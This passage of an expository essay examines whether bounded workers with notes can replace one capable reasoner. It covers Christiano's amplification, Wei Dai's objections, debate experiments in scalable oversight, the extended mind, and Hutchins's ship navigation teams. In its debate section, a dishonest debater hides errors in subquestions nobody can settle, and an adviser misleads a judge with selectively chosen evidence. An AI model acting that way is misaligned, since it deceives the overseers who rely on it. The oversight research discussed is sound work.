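It is much harder to write a good summary without knowing the question. Suppose a worker has read the answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions, and a later worker will need one of those answers, but nobody knows which. If every summary is shorter than $n$ yes-or-no symbols, there are fewer possible summaries than possible sets of answers, so two different sets must share a summary. Those sets differ on at least one answer, and a reader who needs that answer will get it wrong for one of them. A summary that always lets the reader recover the right answer therefore can't be shorter than the full list. If the reader can look up the original record, a very short question is enough, but the reader has to know what to ask.

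Hessian-free optimization shows how this could stop an invention. One worker reports that a certain solver can find the best step, given the Hessian. Another reports that the Hessian has a trillion entries. An overseer who reads both reports would reasonably give up. The first worker didn't mention that the solver only ever multiplies the Hessian by lists of numbers, and much of the invention was noticing that two gradients are enough to do this multiplication. An overseer who already suspected this could ask how the solver uses the Hessian. Someone who had studied both the solver and the gradients in detail might notice the connection without looking for it, but a person who starts out knowing only arithmetic cannot get that far in a day.

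## The view that small explicit pieces of thinking are enough

Christiano thinks no single worker has to be able to invent something like Hessian-free optimization. He hopes there is a small core of simple questions that each take little context to answer, and that enough answers, combined in the right way, add up to reasoning of any quality. Learning calculus and noticing what the solver really needs would then be spread over a huge number of short contributions.

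He doesn't claim to have found this core. If amplification works well, he thinks it is about equally likely to rest on a core people understand explicitly or on a messier one learned from human behavior. In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, he says he wants only to match what AI systems can do when they learn by trial and error from rewards. If such a system can't solve a task, he doesn't mind if amplification can't either. He does want the extra resources amplification needs to become a smaller share of the total as systems grow. He would be pessimistic if a safe version always needed twice as many resources.

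### Meta-execution

Christiano's procedure for dividing the work is called meta-execution. Workers exchange messages made up of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A pointer is like a labeled envelope that a worker can pass on without opening.

In one of his examples, a worker has to find the smallest element of a list, as judged by an agent that can compare two things. The question refers to the first element as [green], the rest of the list as [purple], and the agent as [blue]. The worker sees only these pointers, not what they refer to. The worker might begin by asking whether [purple] is empty, in which case the answer is [green]. Otherwise, the worker asks a new worker for the smallest element of [purple] and gets back another pointer, say [red]. The first worker then asks [blue] whether [green] or [red] is smaller and returns the smaller one. The list could contain ten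 thousand contracts, and the workers who run the search would never read any of them. Comparing two contracts is a separate question, which [blue] can split further.

A worker can also open a pointer to read a message, create a new agent, or finish by replying. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one unit of a budget, which might start at a billion. A worker who delegates a question passes on part of the remaining budget. Nobody can change an existing message, so a pointer always leads to the same thing. To sort a list, for example, a worker makes a new list.

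Christiano wants inputs to be small mainly because a long message could contain an argument that corrupts its reader. To say when one question is simpler than another, he imagines asking a person for a random question. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of getting $Q$, its complexity is

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

so common questions count as simple. Half the time, the person thinks of a random larger question and picks one of its $N$ subquestions. "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ are all the questions that lead to a subquestion $Q'$, then

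$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N} \sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

The subquestion is therefore simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up less than $1/2N$ of the sum. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1 in 32. Roughly, someone who sees the subquestion must not be able to guess which of at least 32 equally common questions it came from. Christiano is sure that this is not the right definition and expects a better one. But it shows that in his scheme, the reader of a simple piece can't tell what it is for, which an expert often relies on knowing.

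### Can limited workers reach any level of ability?

Christiano calls a reasoner universal if a large enough group of its copies can reach any level of ability. If a reasoner is not universal, groups of its copies improve up to some level and then get stuck. He accepts that a group of universal reasoners may still fail at problems for which it lacks the facts or expertise.

He makes this more precise with the idea of reachability. Let $A^+$ be the amplified version of an agent $A$. An agent $C$ is reachable from $A$ if $C$ is no better than $A^+$, or if a chain of agents leads from $A$ to $C$ in which each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, every agent that a given kind of neural network can implement would be reachable from a trivial one.

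Meta-execution easily achieves universality in one sense, because it can run any computer program. Eric Langlois pointed this out in a comment on *Prize for probable problems* that won part of the prize money. One pointer can hold the program's memory and another its current position, while the workers follow the instructions. But as in Searle's room, someone still has to supply the program. Christiano needs the workers to find good methods themselves, guided by their ordinary sense of what makes a helpful answer.

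Christiano argues that if people are universal at all, a core must exist. One could record the answers to every question a person could put into words in a lifetime in a giant table, and consulting it often enough would do whatever a group of such people could do. The argument doesn't establish how small the table can be. He suggests one that covers the billion most common questions, and the disagreement is almost entirely about whether that is enough.

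### A translator who never sees the sentence

Wei Dai proposed translation as a case where small explicit pieces of thinking might not be enough. A bilingual person has encountered a vast number of phrases in both languages and learned to translate between them. She may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind, in which case it goes unused when the work is split so that no worker reads the whole sentence.

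The French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à Marie" means "He stood Marie up." Suppose three workers each translate one piece of it, and report that "il a posé" means "he put," "un lapin" means "a rabbit," and "à Marie" means "to Marie." A fourth worker, given "He put a rabbit to Marie," might reasonably settle on "He gave Marie a rabbit." This is fluent and plausible, and nothing in the three reports suggests that it is wrong. This could happen even if all four workers were the same French speaker, who would have understood the full sentence at once.

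Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to split the task anyway. As the pieces get smaller, he says, the system may end up with no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer" because it keeps only the abilities that can be used in answering simple, common questions. He hopes the group can recover what it lost by learning from outside sources, including human experts, and storing what it learns. Workers could search a collection of French texts for "posé un lapin à" and ask what happens next in each passage. After enough passages in which somebody waits alone in a café, they could infer the meaning without a French speaker.

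This would work for the rabbit, which is in any good dictionary. Wei Dai had a harder standard in mind, that the group translate at least as well as the best neural network trained on pairs of sentences. The only way Wei Dai could see to meet it was for the workers to do the network's calculations by hand. An expert translator would then serve as a "human transistor," and her knowledge of what words mean would go unused.

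Christiano replied that the workers could work out a representation of the sentence's meaning and then express it in the other language, without imitating the network. Wei Dai asked to see this done for a twenty-word sentence about some undisciplined children in a man's class who "couldn't sit still" for longer than a few seconds. Christiano's sketch cuts the sentence in two at every place, asks for the plausible meanings of each part, and then asks how plausible each combination is. There are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting the sentence until only single words remain, but workers who can reuse earlier answers would have only 210 different phrases to interpret. An English speaker can tell in a few seconds that the sentence means the children generally tended to be restless. Christiano conceded that the workers would need a much deeper tree to find this reading, and he wasn't sure they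 could find it without searching a very large database.

Wei Dai drew a more general worry from this. A network can learn to translate without learning linguistics, but workers who translate explicitly need linguistics, which may be harder for a machine to learn than translation. Christiano agreed that amplification works only if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task.

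Correcting mistakes is also difficult. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, training adjusts all its weights a little, and nobody has to know what went wrong. A tree of workers has to find the cause. The AI safety researcher William Saunders suggested that the workers could trace an error back and add the missing fact, such as the fact that a certain vase is breakable, to a database. Wei Dai asked what would happen if the workers lacked a concept such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it). They would have to reinvent part of linguistics before they could record the correction. Christiano answered that the network improves without doing science and that amplification should use whatever mechanism the network uses. When Wei Dai asked how the workers would find that mechanism, Christiano said they would need some trial and error, which he considered risky and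 wanted to minimize. He also admitted that the mechanism would sometimes be a rule that works for no reason anyone can detect.

Wei Dai thought the plan could be safe if it split tasks finely enough, or as capable as rival systems if it didn't, but not both. Christiano replied that copying human expertise raises its own problems, and that he was only trying to compete with certain training methods.

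The same objection applies to being helpful. Christiano wants the workers to be corrigible, meaning disposed to help their users, keep them informed and leave them able to correct the system. Wei Dai argued that people do this partly by building up a picture of the user and weighing considerations in ways they can't spell out, and that workers who see only fragments would therefore take requests too literally. In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and half of it went to Wei Dai for this argument and the discussion around it. *Prize for probable problems*, the announcement, had already listed one possible dealbreaker as the chance that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person but impossible to split safely.

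### Insight as a search

Wei Dai also asked whether amplification could reproduce what happens when someone thinks about a problem for hours or years and a solution suddenly comes to mind. Presumably the brain has been trying different ways to frame the problem, but the person can't observe how. Christiano agreed that this is the same case as translation. He answered that if a machine can learn to be creative by trial and error, amplification can too, because it can include the same search.

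Saunders explained how this might work. Suppose a solution is a string of ten 0s and 1s that the workers can recognize when they see it. They can find it by trying all 1,024 strings. An agent trained on many such searches may learn to estimate how likely a given beginning is to lead to a solution. A string of twenty digits has more than a million possibilities, but if the estimates are reliable, the workers can build the solution one digit at a time, comparing only two options at each step.

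In Wei Dai's counterexample, a machine has tacit knowledge in the form of a shortcut it cannot pass on. The agent solves ten-digit problems quickly because it has picked up a pattern in the first digit. Given an eleven-digit problem, the overseer sets the first digit to 0 and asks one copy of the agent to find the other ten, then sets it to 1 and asks another copy. Neither copy can use the pattern, because the overseer has already fixed the digit it applies to, so each has to try 1,024 strings again. The overseer would have split the problem differently if it had known about the pattern, but it has no way to find out what the agent has learned.

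Saunders replied that not every shortcut has to carry over, as long as enough do for the search to keep getting deeper. That seems right for strings of digits, but it is harder to apply to a research problem, where the workers may not recognize a solution or know how far a half-formed idea is from one.

### From a picture to a single pixel

Image recognition seems even harder to split than translation, since people usually see a cat without noticing any steps. Saunders reports that a game persuaded Christiano it might be possible. Two players see a picture that is hidden from a judge. One says that it shows a cat, because it has pointed ears. If the other disputes this, the first offers a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about one pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano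 played three rounds and came to believe that an honest player wins quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify pictures by working through the same kinds of claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat.

The game supports the first conclusion much better than the second. Suppose a picture has a million pixels and each claim rests on ten simpler ones, so that six steps lead from "cat" to a pixel. A dispute follows one branch, so the judge hears six claims and checks one pixel. Workers who start from the pixels may have to settle all 111,111 claims above them. Enough cheap labor might make that possible, but it wouldn't replace the players' other advantage, which was that they had already seen the cat and knew which claims to make. Someone with only a grid of colors would have to think of looking for ears, or for something else if the cat is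 curled up with its ears hidden, and that is harder than checking a claim someone else has made.

Even checking a single pixel can be harder than the game makes it seem. In a cat-or-dog version, one player revealed a dark gray pixel and said it belonged to a pupil. The other revealed a nearly black pixel beside it, which was the real pupil. The first player had given the true color and was wrong only about which part of the eye it showed, so the judge needed to know something about eyes as well as pixels.

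OpenAI automated a simpler version, in which a classifier acted as judge and had to identify an image from a few pixels chosen by two debaters who saw all of it. The full image represented more information than a human could take in, and each pixel represented one point in a discussion. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 rerun, divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. The judge identified 61 percent of handwritten digits from randomly chosen cells. In another test, a second classifier saw the whole picture and gave an answer, and a program chose the four cells that made the judge most confident in that answer. The judge then identified 99 percent of the digits.

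So a very small message can be enough if its sender has seen everything. But a sender who chooses what to include can also mislead. When the judge had trained only on random cells, a single adviser who argued for whatever answer the judge would accept became less accurate as it got better at choosing cells. Adding an opponent prevented this decline. Judges that had trained on cells chosen by advisers did about as well with one adviser as with two debaters.

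### Recent work on debate

Scalable oversight is the task of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still lists amplification as one method for it, but much recent work studies debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Debate keeps the part of Christiano's idea that the image game supports. A capable model considers the whole problem, and small explicit steps help someone else check its answer. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues measure a debate's efficiency by the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. This measures the judge's effort but not what the debaters had to understand first.

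Splitting a problem can also hide an error. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subquestions so difficult that nobody can settle them. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say which piece is wrong. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), this happened without prompting in earlier experiments. The paper proposes that one debater split the problem and the other only estimate how likely each piece is to be true. The first then picks an estimate to challenge, and the debate continues on that piece. The second debater no longer has to find the flaw, but it needs good estimates for pieces it can't check.

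Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41 percent of the time before a debate and 58 percent after it. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate did better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This weakens the case that explicit steps can make up for a weak judge.

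An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rounds made almost no difference. The judges may have gained mainly from having a second capable model point out a problem, and little from following the dispute down to simpler claims. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives more support to small steps. In its method, the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify, which improved the judge's accuracy over standard debate by 12.9% on average. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the gap between the system and its overseer grew.

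Wei Dai's objection also applies to debate, and it becomes harder to answer when the skill belongs to a machine. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, understands them intuitively far better than any human does. No expert can explain that understanding to the workers. Christiano later described a version of the problem with Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. A model learns Klingon and English from separate texts, and no person speaks both. One debater says that "qapla" means a great success, and the other says a minor one. They can quote passages that use the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and they can't interpret it until they agree on what its other words mean. The model learned the word from a huge number of passages that it may not be able to recall. Christiano knew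 of no method for such cases that would keep working as models improved, and he thought such cases justified the doubts of researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

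## The view that notes can serve as a reasoner's memory

The workers in Christiano's scheme forget everything at the end of a short task. But people with poor memories can get a lot done with a notebook. If writing can replace memory, a thousand workers who each read the notes, work for ten minutes and add to the notes may be much like one person who works on a problem for a month.

### Inga and Otto

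*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that written notes can serve as a reasoner's memory. In its thought experiment, two people hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere and consults when he needs it. He finds 53rd Street in the notebook and walks there too.

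Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook. If we said that he believed only that the address was in his notebook, we would have to mention the notebook in every explanation of what he does all day, yet nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook lists 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so in their view the two men have different beliefs even though they are physically identical.

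The argument relies on the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the thinking. Suppose a player has to decide whether a shape on a screen fits a slot. She can turn the shape in her imagination, press a button that turns it on the screen, or, in the future, use a brain implant that turns it just as fast. Clark and Chalmers see no deep difference between the implant and the button, because they do the same job.

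Clark and Chalmers don't count all writing as memory. They point to four features of Otto's notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it might help, he can get at the information easily, he automatically believes what he reads in it, and the entries are there because he consciously accepted them in the past. They are unsure whether past acceptance is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing, but they consider the other features crucial. Otto can't read the notebook in the shower or in the dark, but they think this matters no more than Inga being unable to use her memory while asleep. If he had only looked the address up once in a guidebook, they would be much less inclined to say that he had believed it all along.

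### Is the notebook part of Otto's mind?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a mind is different from being part of one. A kidney works only because the heart pumps blood through it, but that doesn't make the heart part of the kidney. They also hold that ink means something only because people agree on how to read it, whereas a thought has its meaning without anyone's interpretation. Clark replies that he never claimed a notebook could think by itself. A single brain cell can't think either, but it is still part of a thinking system. His argument rests on the job the entry does for Otto, which the connection merely makes possible.

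If bounded workers' notes let them solve a problem, they have solved it, whether or not philosophers count the notes as part of a mind.

The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that people think better with notebooks but denies that the notebook is part of the thinking. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a general disagreement between supporters of embedded cognition, who treat such aids as part of a thinker's surroundings, and supporters of the extended mind, who treat some of them as literal parts of the mind. Rupert adds that human memory has quirks a notebook lacks. For instance, a friend's old phone number can interfere with learning the new one. Clark and Chalmers regard differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. According to *Enacting Media*, Clark has also emphasized that outside aids are useful because they complement what a brain and body can do alone.

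Unlike notes, memories often come to mind without deliberate search, which matters a good deal for divided work. An engineer who glances at the footbridge's steel bolts might think of corrosion, whereas Otto would first have to think of looking it up. He could have every relevant fact about the bridge in his notebook and still lack an integrated understanding of it.

Kim Sterelny's objection, the most serious of the three for bounded workers, is that people share many of their tools and records with others who may be careless or dishonest, so a sensible reader checks what they contain, whereas nobody else can write in Inga's memory. Clark and Chalmers answer a similar worry by noting that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that this possibility alone doesn't mean she has no beliefs. That seems fair for a notebook that never leaves Otto's pocket. It is much less convincing for notes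 that thousands of workers write and read, because one false entry can mislead everyone who reads it later.

### How marks and objects change the work

Otto's notebook only stores facts, but paper can also help with a calculation. Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, describe how someone multiplies 965 by 273 with a pencil. She recalls the multiplication table and the procedure, and sees on the page the digits and how the partial results line up. She writes 2,895, 67,550 and 193,000 under one another and adds them column by column, so she never has to keep more than a few digits in mind.

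People also move things around in order to think. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied this with the video game Tetris, in which pieces fall one at a time and the player turns and shifts each one to fill rows at the bottom of the screen. They recorded the timing of every keystroke and compared people with a program that decides where a piece should go and then makes only the moves needed to get it there. Such a program would turn a piece with four orientations 1.5 times on average. People turned pieces more than the program would, and sometimes began before a piece had fully appeared.

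Kirsh and Maglio argue that the extra turns save mental effort. A player can turn a piece on the screen in as little as a tenth of a second, plus perhaps two tenths to choose the button. Kirsh and Maglio estimated from a pilot test with three players that turning it mentally takes about a second. An early turn also reveals the hidden part of a piece 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to turn a piece early when neither its visible part nor its column showed which piece it was. Yet in interviews, no player reported noticing that different pieces start in different columns, so their play used information they could not have written in a note.

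In about 1 percent of drops, the player first ran the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns. Players dropped pieces from an average of 13 to 16 squares up, but from 19 or 20 after this check, where the column is harder to judge. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions because their main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. They distinguish these from pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to the goal. A single turn can do both, so the evidence comes mostly from the overall pattern. Some kinds of backtracking become more common as players improve, which would be odd if they were just mistakes. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, examine the further idea that extra turns prime a player's memory.

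A handoff note usually records the outcome of the work. Anyone tidying a record of the game would delete the moves that took the piece to the wall and back, since the piece ends where it began. Similarly, a researcher who spends a morning drawing diagrams and crossing them out may learn more from drawing them than from the last diagram, but her successor receives only the last diagram.

Objects can also enforce rules that people would otherwise have to remember. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) gave 18 students three versions of a puzzle about a waitress rearranging three objects of different sizes. She may move only one object at a time, may put an object only where it will be the largest, and may take only the largest object from any place. With oranges on plates, the students had to memorize all three rules. With rings on poles, they memorized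 only the first two, because a ring can't come off while another is on top of it. With full cups of coffee, they memorized only the first, because a cup couldn't be moved with another on top, and putting a smaller cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee.

The three versions are the same puzzle underneath, but students found the oranges hardest and the coffee easiest by time, moves and errors, though the difference between rings and coffee could be due to chance. All the errors broke memorized rules, not built-in ones. The cups may also have led students to a good strategy, getting the smallest object into its final place first. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with coffee, but in only 11 with oranges and 10 with rings. In another experiment, with 36 students, puzzles were easier when an object's position carried the information than when its size or color did. So even the layout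 of a shared chart can make a problem easier or harder.

The load sheet for the footbridge could use the same principle. If it adds up the weights and blocks any entry that takes the total above 10 tonnes, the workers don't have to know the limit. Somebody still has to think of the rule and build it in, as Zhang and Norman did with the cups. When they later asked students to state the built-in rules, few could. Workers who don't know the sheet's rules could use it successfully and still be unable to tell when a rule no longer suits the design.

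### Inheriting a stranger's notebook

Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas a worker given a narrow task reads notes that strangers wrote. Clark and Chalmers did not have such workers in mind, but their conditions for counting a notebook as memory suggest where problems would arise.

Constant use is the easiest condition to meet, since the system can show the notes to every worker at the start of every shift. But Otto has used the same notebook long enough to know where to find things in it. The notes are more like the guidebook for a worker who sees them for only ten minutes.

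Giving a newcomer easy access to the notes is harder. A researcher who writes two pages every working day would have about 340 pages after eight months. At two minutes a page, a newcomer would need more than eleven hours to read them, and in a ten-minute shift she could read five pages and do nothing else. A current language model could read all 340 very quickly, but only if its designers let it see that much, and part of the reason for using bounded workers was to show each of them very little.

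Otto trusts his entries because he made them, but a newcomer can't tell whether "53rd Street" came from a map or a guess. When Otto's twin walks to 51st Street, he finds no museum and can correct the entry. Workers in a chain may copy the wrong address many times before anyone goes to look. Someone who sees it in two notes may also take the repetition as confirmation.

Otto also knows what his entries are for. If he has written "closed Tuesdays" under the address, he knows he means the museum. A stranger who finds the same words in a list of addresses may not know what is closed or why it mattered.

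Chains of copies of one AI model may have less trouble. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person, such as a close partner, could do for someone what the notebook does for Otto, given enough trust, reliance and easy access. A copy will probably read an abbreviation as the writer meant it and apply the same standards for what counts as checked. But it knows only what the note tells it about the writer's shift, and it will probably see no problem with an omission that the writer thought harmless.

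### What a note must contain

The worker who designed the footbridge's deck could simply write "Aluminum deck, 5.8 tonnes." A more useful note would add the purpose of the work, the attempts that failed, how sure the writer is, and what to do next:

> The deck is aluminum and weighs 5.8 tonnes. It has to be light because the supports can bear 10 tonnes, including the fittings. A steel deck came to 8 tonnes. Timber came to 5.5 but bent too much over the 12-meter span. The 5.8 comes from the supplier's table, and nobody has weighed the joints. The next step is to find out what the fittings are made of.

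Anyone who knows that the supports also carry the fittings can work out by subtraction that only 4.2 tonnes remain for the fittings, although their designer has a limit of 5 tonnes. Stating the purpose exposes the mistake in how the job was split. It also works against Christiano's measure of simplicity, which favors questions whose reader can't guess what they are for. The more a note fills in what a newcomer doesn't know about the project, the more it reveals of the context that the scheme was meant to withhold.

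People tend to leave failed attempts out of their notes because they have nothing to show for them. Suppose ten approaches look equally good, only one works, and each shift tries one. Workers who know which approaches have already failed need 5.5 shifts on average, while workers who choose at random without that record need 10. Copies of one model could do even worse without the record, because they may all pick the same approach. The reason for a failure is also useful. If the span later shrinks to 8 meters, readers can see from the remark about timber that timber is worth reconsidering.

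The remark about the supplier's table partly substitutes for the trust that Otto has in his own entries. With it, the next worker can tell which number to check if there is time for only one. But later writers have to preserve the remark, and "5.8, joints not weighed" can easily become "5.8" after two rounds of summarizing.

The suggested next step lets a newcomer start at once, and here it directs them straight to the steel bolts. A bad suggestion could mislead many workers, since none of them has much time to question it.

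Good notes also take time. A worker who needs two minutes to read the last note and three to write the next spends half of a ten-minute shift on notes. Whether the notes are worth that time is a question for experiments, such as those in which people solve puzzles in relays or AI agents keep notes on long tasks.

A worker also can't write down what she doesn't know she is using, as with the Tetris players and their columns. Handing over the working material itself may help, much as one ship's navigator passes a marked chart to the next. A newcomer who inherits the deck as a computer model can put loads on it and watch where it bends, and may notice something her predecessor never put into words.

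### Generative AI as the notebook

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people naturally build thinking systems out of brains and outside resources, and that generative AI continues this practice, though he wants people to get better at judging when to trust it. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, he says that outside information is part of someone's mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core," and he expects more personalized AI to make this routine. A New Scientist article reports his concern that people who rely on such services are vulnerable if the services become unavailable.

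Such a system could be very useful to a chain of workers, because a language model could read all 340 pages and answer a newcomer's questions in a sentence or two. It might also mention corrosion when she asks only about the price of bolts, which an ordinary notebook can't do. But its answer may be something nobody wrote down or accepted earlier, whereas Otto reads only what he wrote himself. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept for what generative AI makes possible, using drawing and writing as examples.

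A careful newcomer would therefore have to check important answers against the original pages, which she doesn't have time to do. And a model that has read the whole archive and can relate its parts to one another is much closer to the single powerful reasoner that Ought hoped to replace with many weak, bounded workers.

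## The view that a group can know what none of its members knows

If a notebook can be part of Otto's memory, perhaps a chart that ten people share can be part of a group's memory. The best-known evidence for this view comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how sailors work out where their ship is. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats a whole navigation team as one thinking system and argues that groups must have abilities nobody could predict from knowing the members. Researchers call this approach distributed cognition, the study of thinking as a process spread over people and instruments.

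### One position fix

Hutchins's ship, which he calls the *Palau*, was a US Navy helicopter transport. On the open sea, one sailor usually does the navigation. Near a harbor, the calculations can be too much for one person, so a team of up to ten takes over. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the team's basic cycle, which it usually repeats every three minutes.

Two bearing takers stand on opposite sides of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they sight three preselected landmarks through telescopes that also show the compass direction. One of them reports, say, "one six seven" for a tower. A recorder on the bridge writes this in a log and repeats it aloud to the plotter, who sets a protractor-like tool to 167 degrees and draws a line through the tower's symbol on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on that line. A second landmark gives a second line, the ship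 is where the two cross, and a third line checks that position.

The chart saves the plotter from doing algebra. Let the ship be at $(x, y)$, measured east and north, and let landmark $i$ be at $(x_i, y_i)$. If the landmark's bearing is $\beta_i$, measured clockwise from north, then

$$(x_i - x)\cos\beta_i = (y_i - y)\sin\beta_i$$

Two landmarks give two such equations, which is enough to find $x$ and $y$. The plotter never sees the equations, but draws a pencil line for each, and the lines cross at the solution. In Hutchins's view, such tools turn the problem into one that calls for different abilities, in this case lining up a ruler instead of doing trigonometry. He denies that they amplify anyone's mental abilities.

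The three-minute cycle also makes it easier to calculate the ship's speed. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3*, a guide for students at the University of California, San Diego, notes that people can do this in many ways, each with its own mix of mental and physical resources. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so the navigator can estimate the speed in knots by dropping two zeros from the number of yards covered between fixes. A ship that covers 1,500 yards is making about 15 knots.

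Nobody on the team follows everything. The recorder writes when a number comes over the intercom, and the plotter draws when the recorder speaks. But several of them can read the result on the chart. An ordinary fix therefore shows that a group can work out something that no member worked out alone, as when eleven workers add up forty weights, but not that the group knows something that no member knows.

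### Sailors who had done one another's jobs

A bearing taker is much like a bounded worker, since he can do his job while thinking of 167 as just three digits. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly many mistakes, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them.

Geometry explains part of this success. Two lines will usually cross somewhere even if one is wrong, so the navigator can't detect a mistake from them. Three accurate lines form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes it larger. Suppose the tower is 3 kilometers away and the bearing taker reports 176 degrees instead of 167. The line then misses the ship by about 470 meters, which is hard to overlook on a harbor chart. Designers could build similar checks into the handoffs between workers with narrow tasks.

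The sailors' careers account for another part. Sailors start with the simplest jobs, gathering data, and move up to processing it, so anyone who notices a bad number has probably done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins think this career path arose by accident, but it helps a great deal with finding the cause of a mistake, which may require working out how someone else was thinking.

In one example, a novice was on a ship directly west of its harbor at noon. Someone asked him how much farther west the ship could go and still be back by 1600. He marked the point four hours' sailing from the harbor. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected at once that the ship would not be back in time if it went that far. If the ship was one hour out, it had three hours to spare and could go west for half of them before turning around. The novice had used a method suited to the more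 familiar question of how far away a place is. Someone who received only his answer could have rejected it, but would have had a harder time seeing what he needed to learn.

The sailors could also see and hear one another. The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes that the posts were close enough together for senior sailors to supervise juniors, help them and take over their work. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and only watched for mistakes. According to UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, the sailors used whatever was around them to settle what a message meant, since its words did not fix its meaning.

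A strictly narrow interface removes most of this. Copies of one AI model would have an advantage over human strangers, because each copy could do any other copy's job. But Seifert and Hutchins list access to the faulty work and knowledge of how to do it as separate requirements for detecting an error, and a copy that sees only "167" has no access to the sighting. Narrow jobs were a problem even on the ships, where bearing takers often missed errors they would have recognized if they had thought of the number as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins suggest displaying the full circle of directions on the compass as a reminder.

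Hutchins simulated groups of small neural networks that exchanged information while interpreting a situation, and found that more communication did not always help. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, plays a part in such models. If the members of a group hear the first guess before they have examined the evidence themselves, they may all look for reasons to accept it.

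### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins's strongest case for group knowledge began with a breakdown as the ship was entering a harbor. The crew lost the gyrocompass, which shows directions relative to true north, so that bearings can go straight onto the chart. Without it, a navigator has to work out each one as a sum:

$$\text{true bearing} = \text{relative bearing} + \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation}$$

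The relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the ship's bow, and the heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. Three landmarks require nine additions if someone does each sum from scratch. But heading, deviation and variation are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its course, so adding them once and reusing the subtotal takes only five additions.

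*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a team whose rather chaotic search ended in a stable arrangement, much like one a good designer might have chosen. The team tried 13 orderings of the terms in its calculation, and no picture of its work as a whole guided the changes (UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*). Some of the arrangement came from deliberate thought, but the division of the mental work arose as people adjusted to what each saw as the immediate task. For example, a recorder might start passing on a subtotal because it is quicker to say, and a plotter might then stop doing that addition, without either planning a new system. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

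The group may therefore have briefly had a method that nobody in it could have described. This is much better evidence for the view than an ordinary fix provides. But the sailors knew the work and could hear one another, and a wrong sum would have shown up on the chart within minutes. They were also rearranging a sum that navigators had long known how to do.

The sociologist Bruno Latour expected this last objection. In his contribution to Keller and Bazerman's symposium, he imagines a critic who accepts that sailors think as a group but denies that the same was true of people like Galileo and Mercator, who made the sailors' maps and instruments possible. Latour replies that historians and sociologists have found the same pattern in major discoveries. "Laboratories think, communities discover," he writes. That may be right, but the evidence has to come from studies of research, including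 collaborative mathematics, because Hutchins's sailors were only trying to find their own position.

### A result with ninety-nine authors

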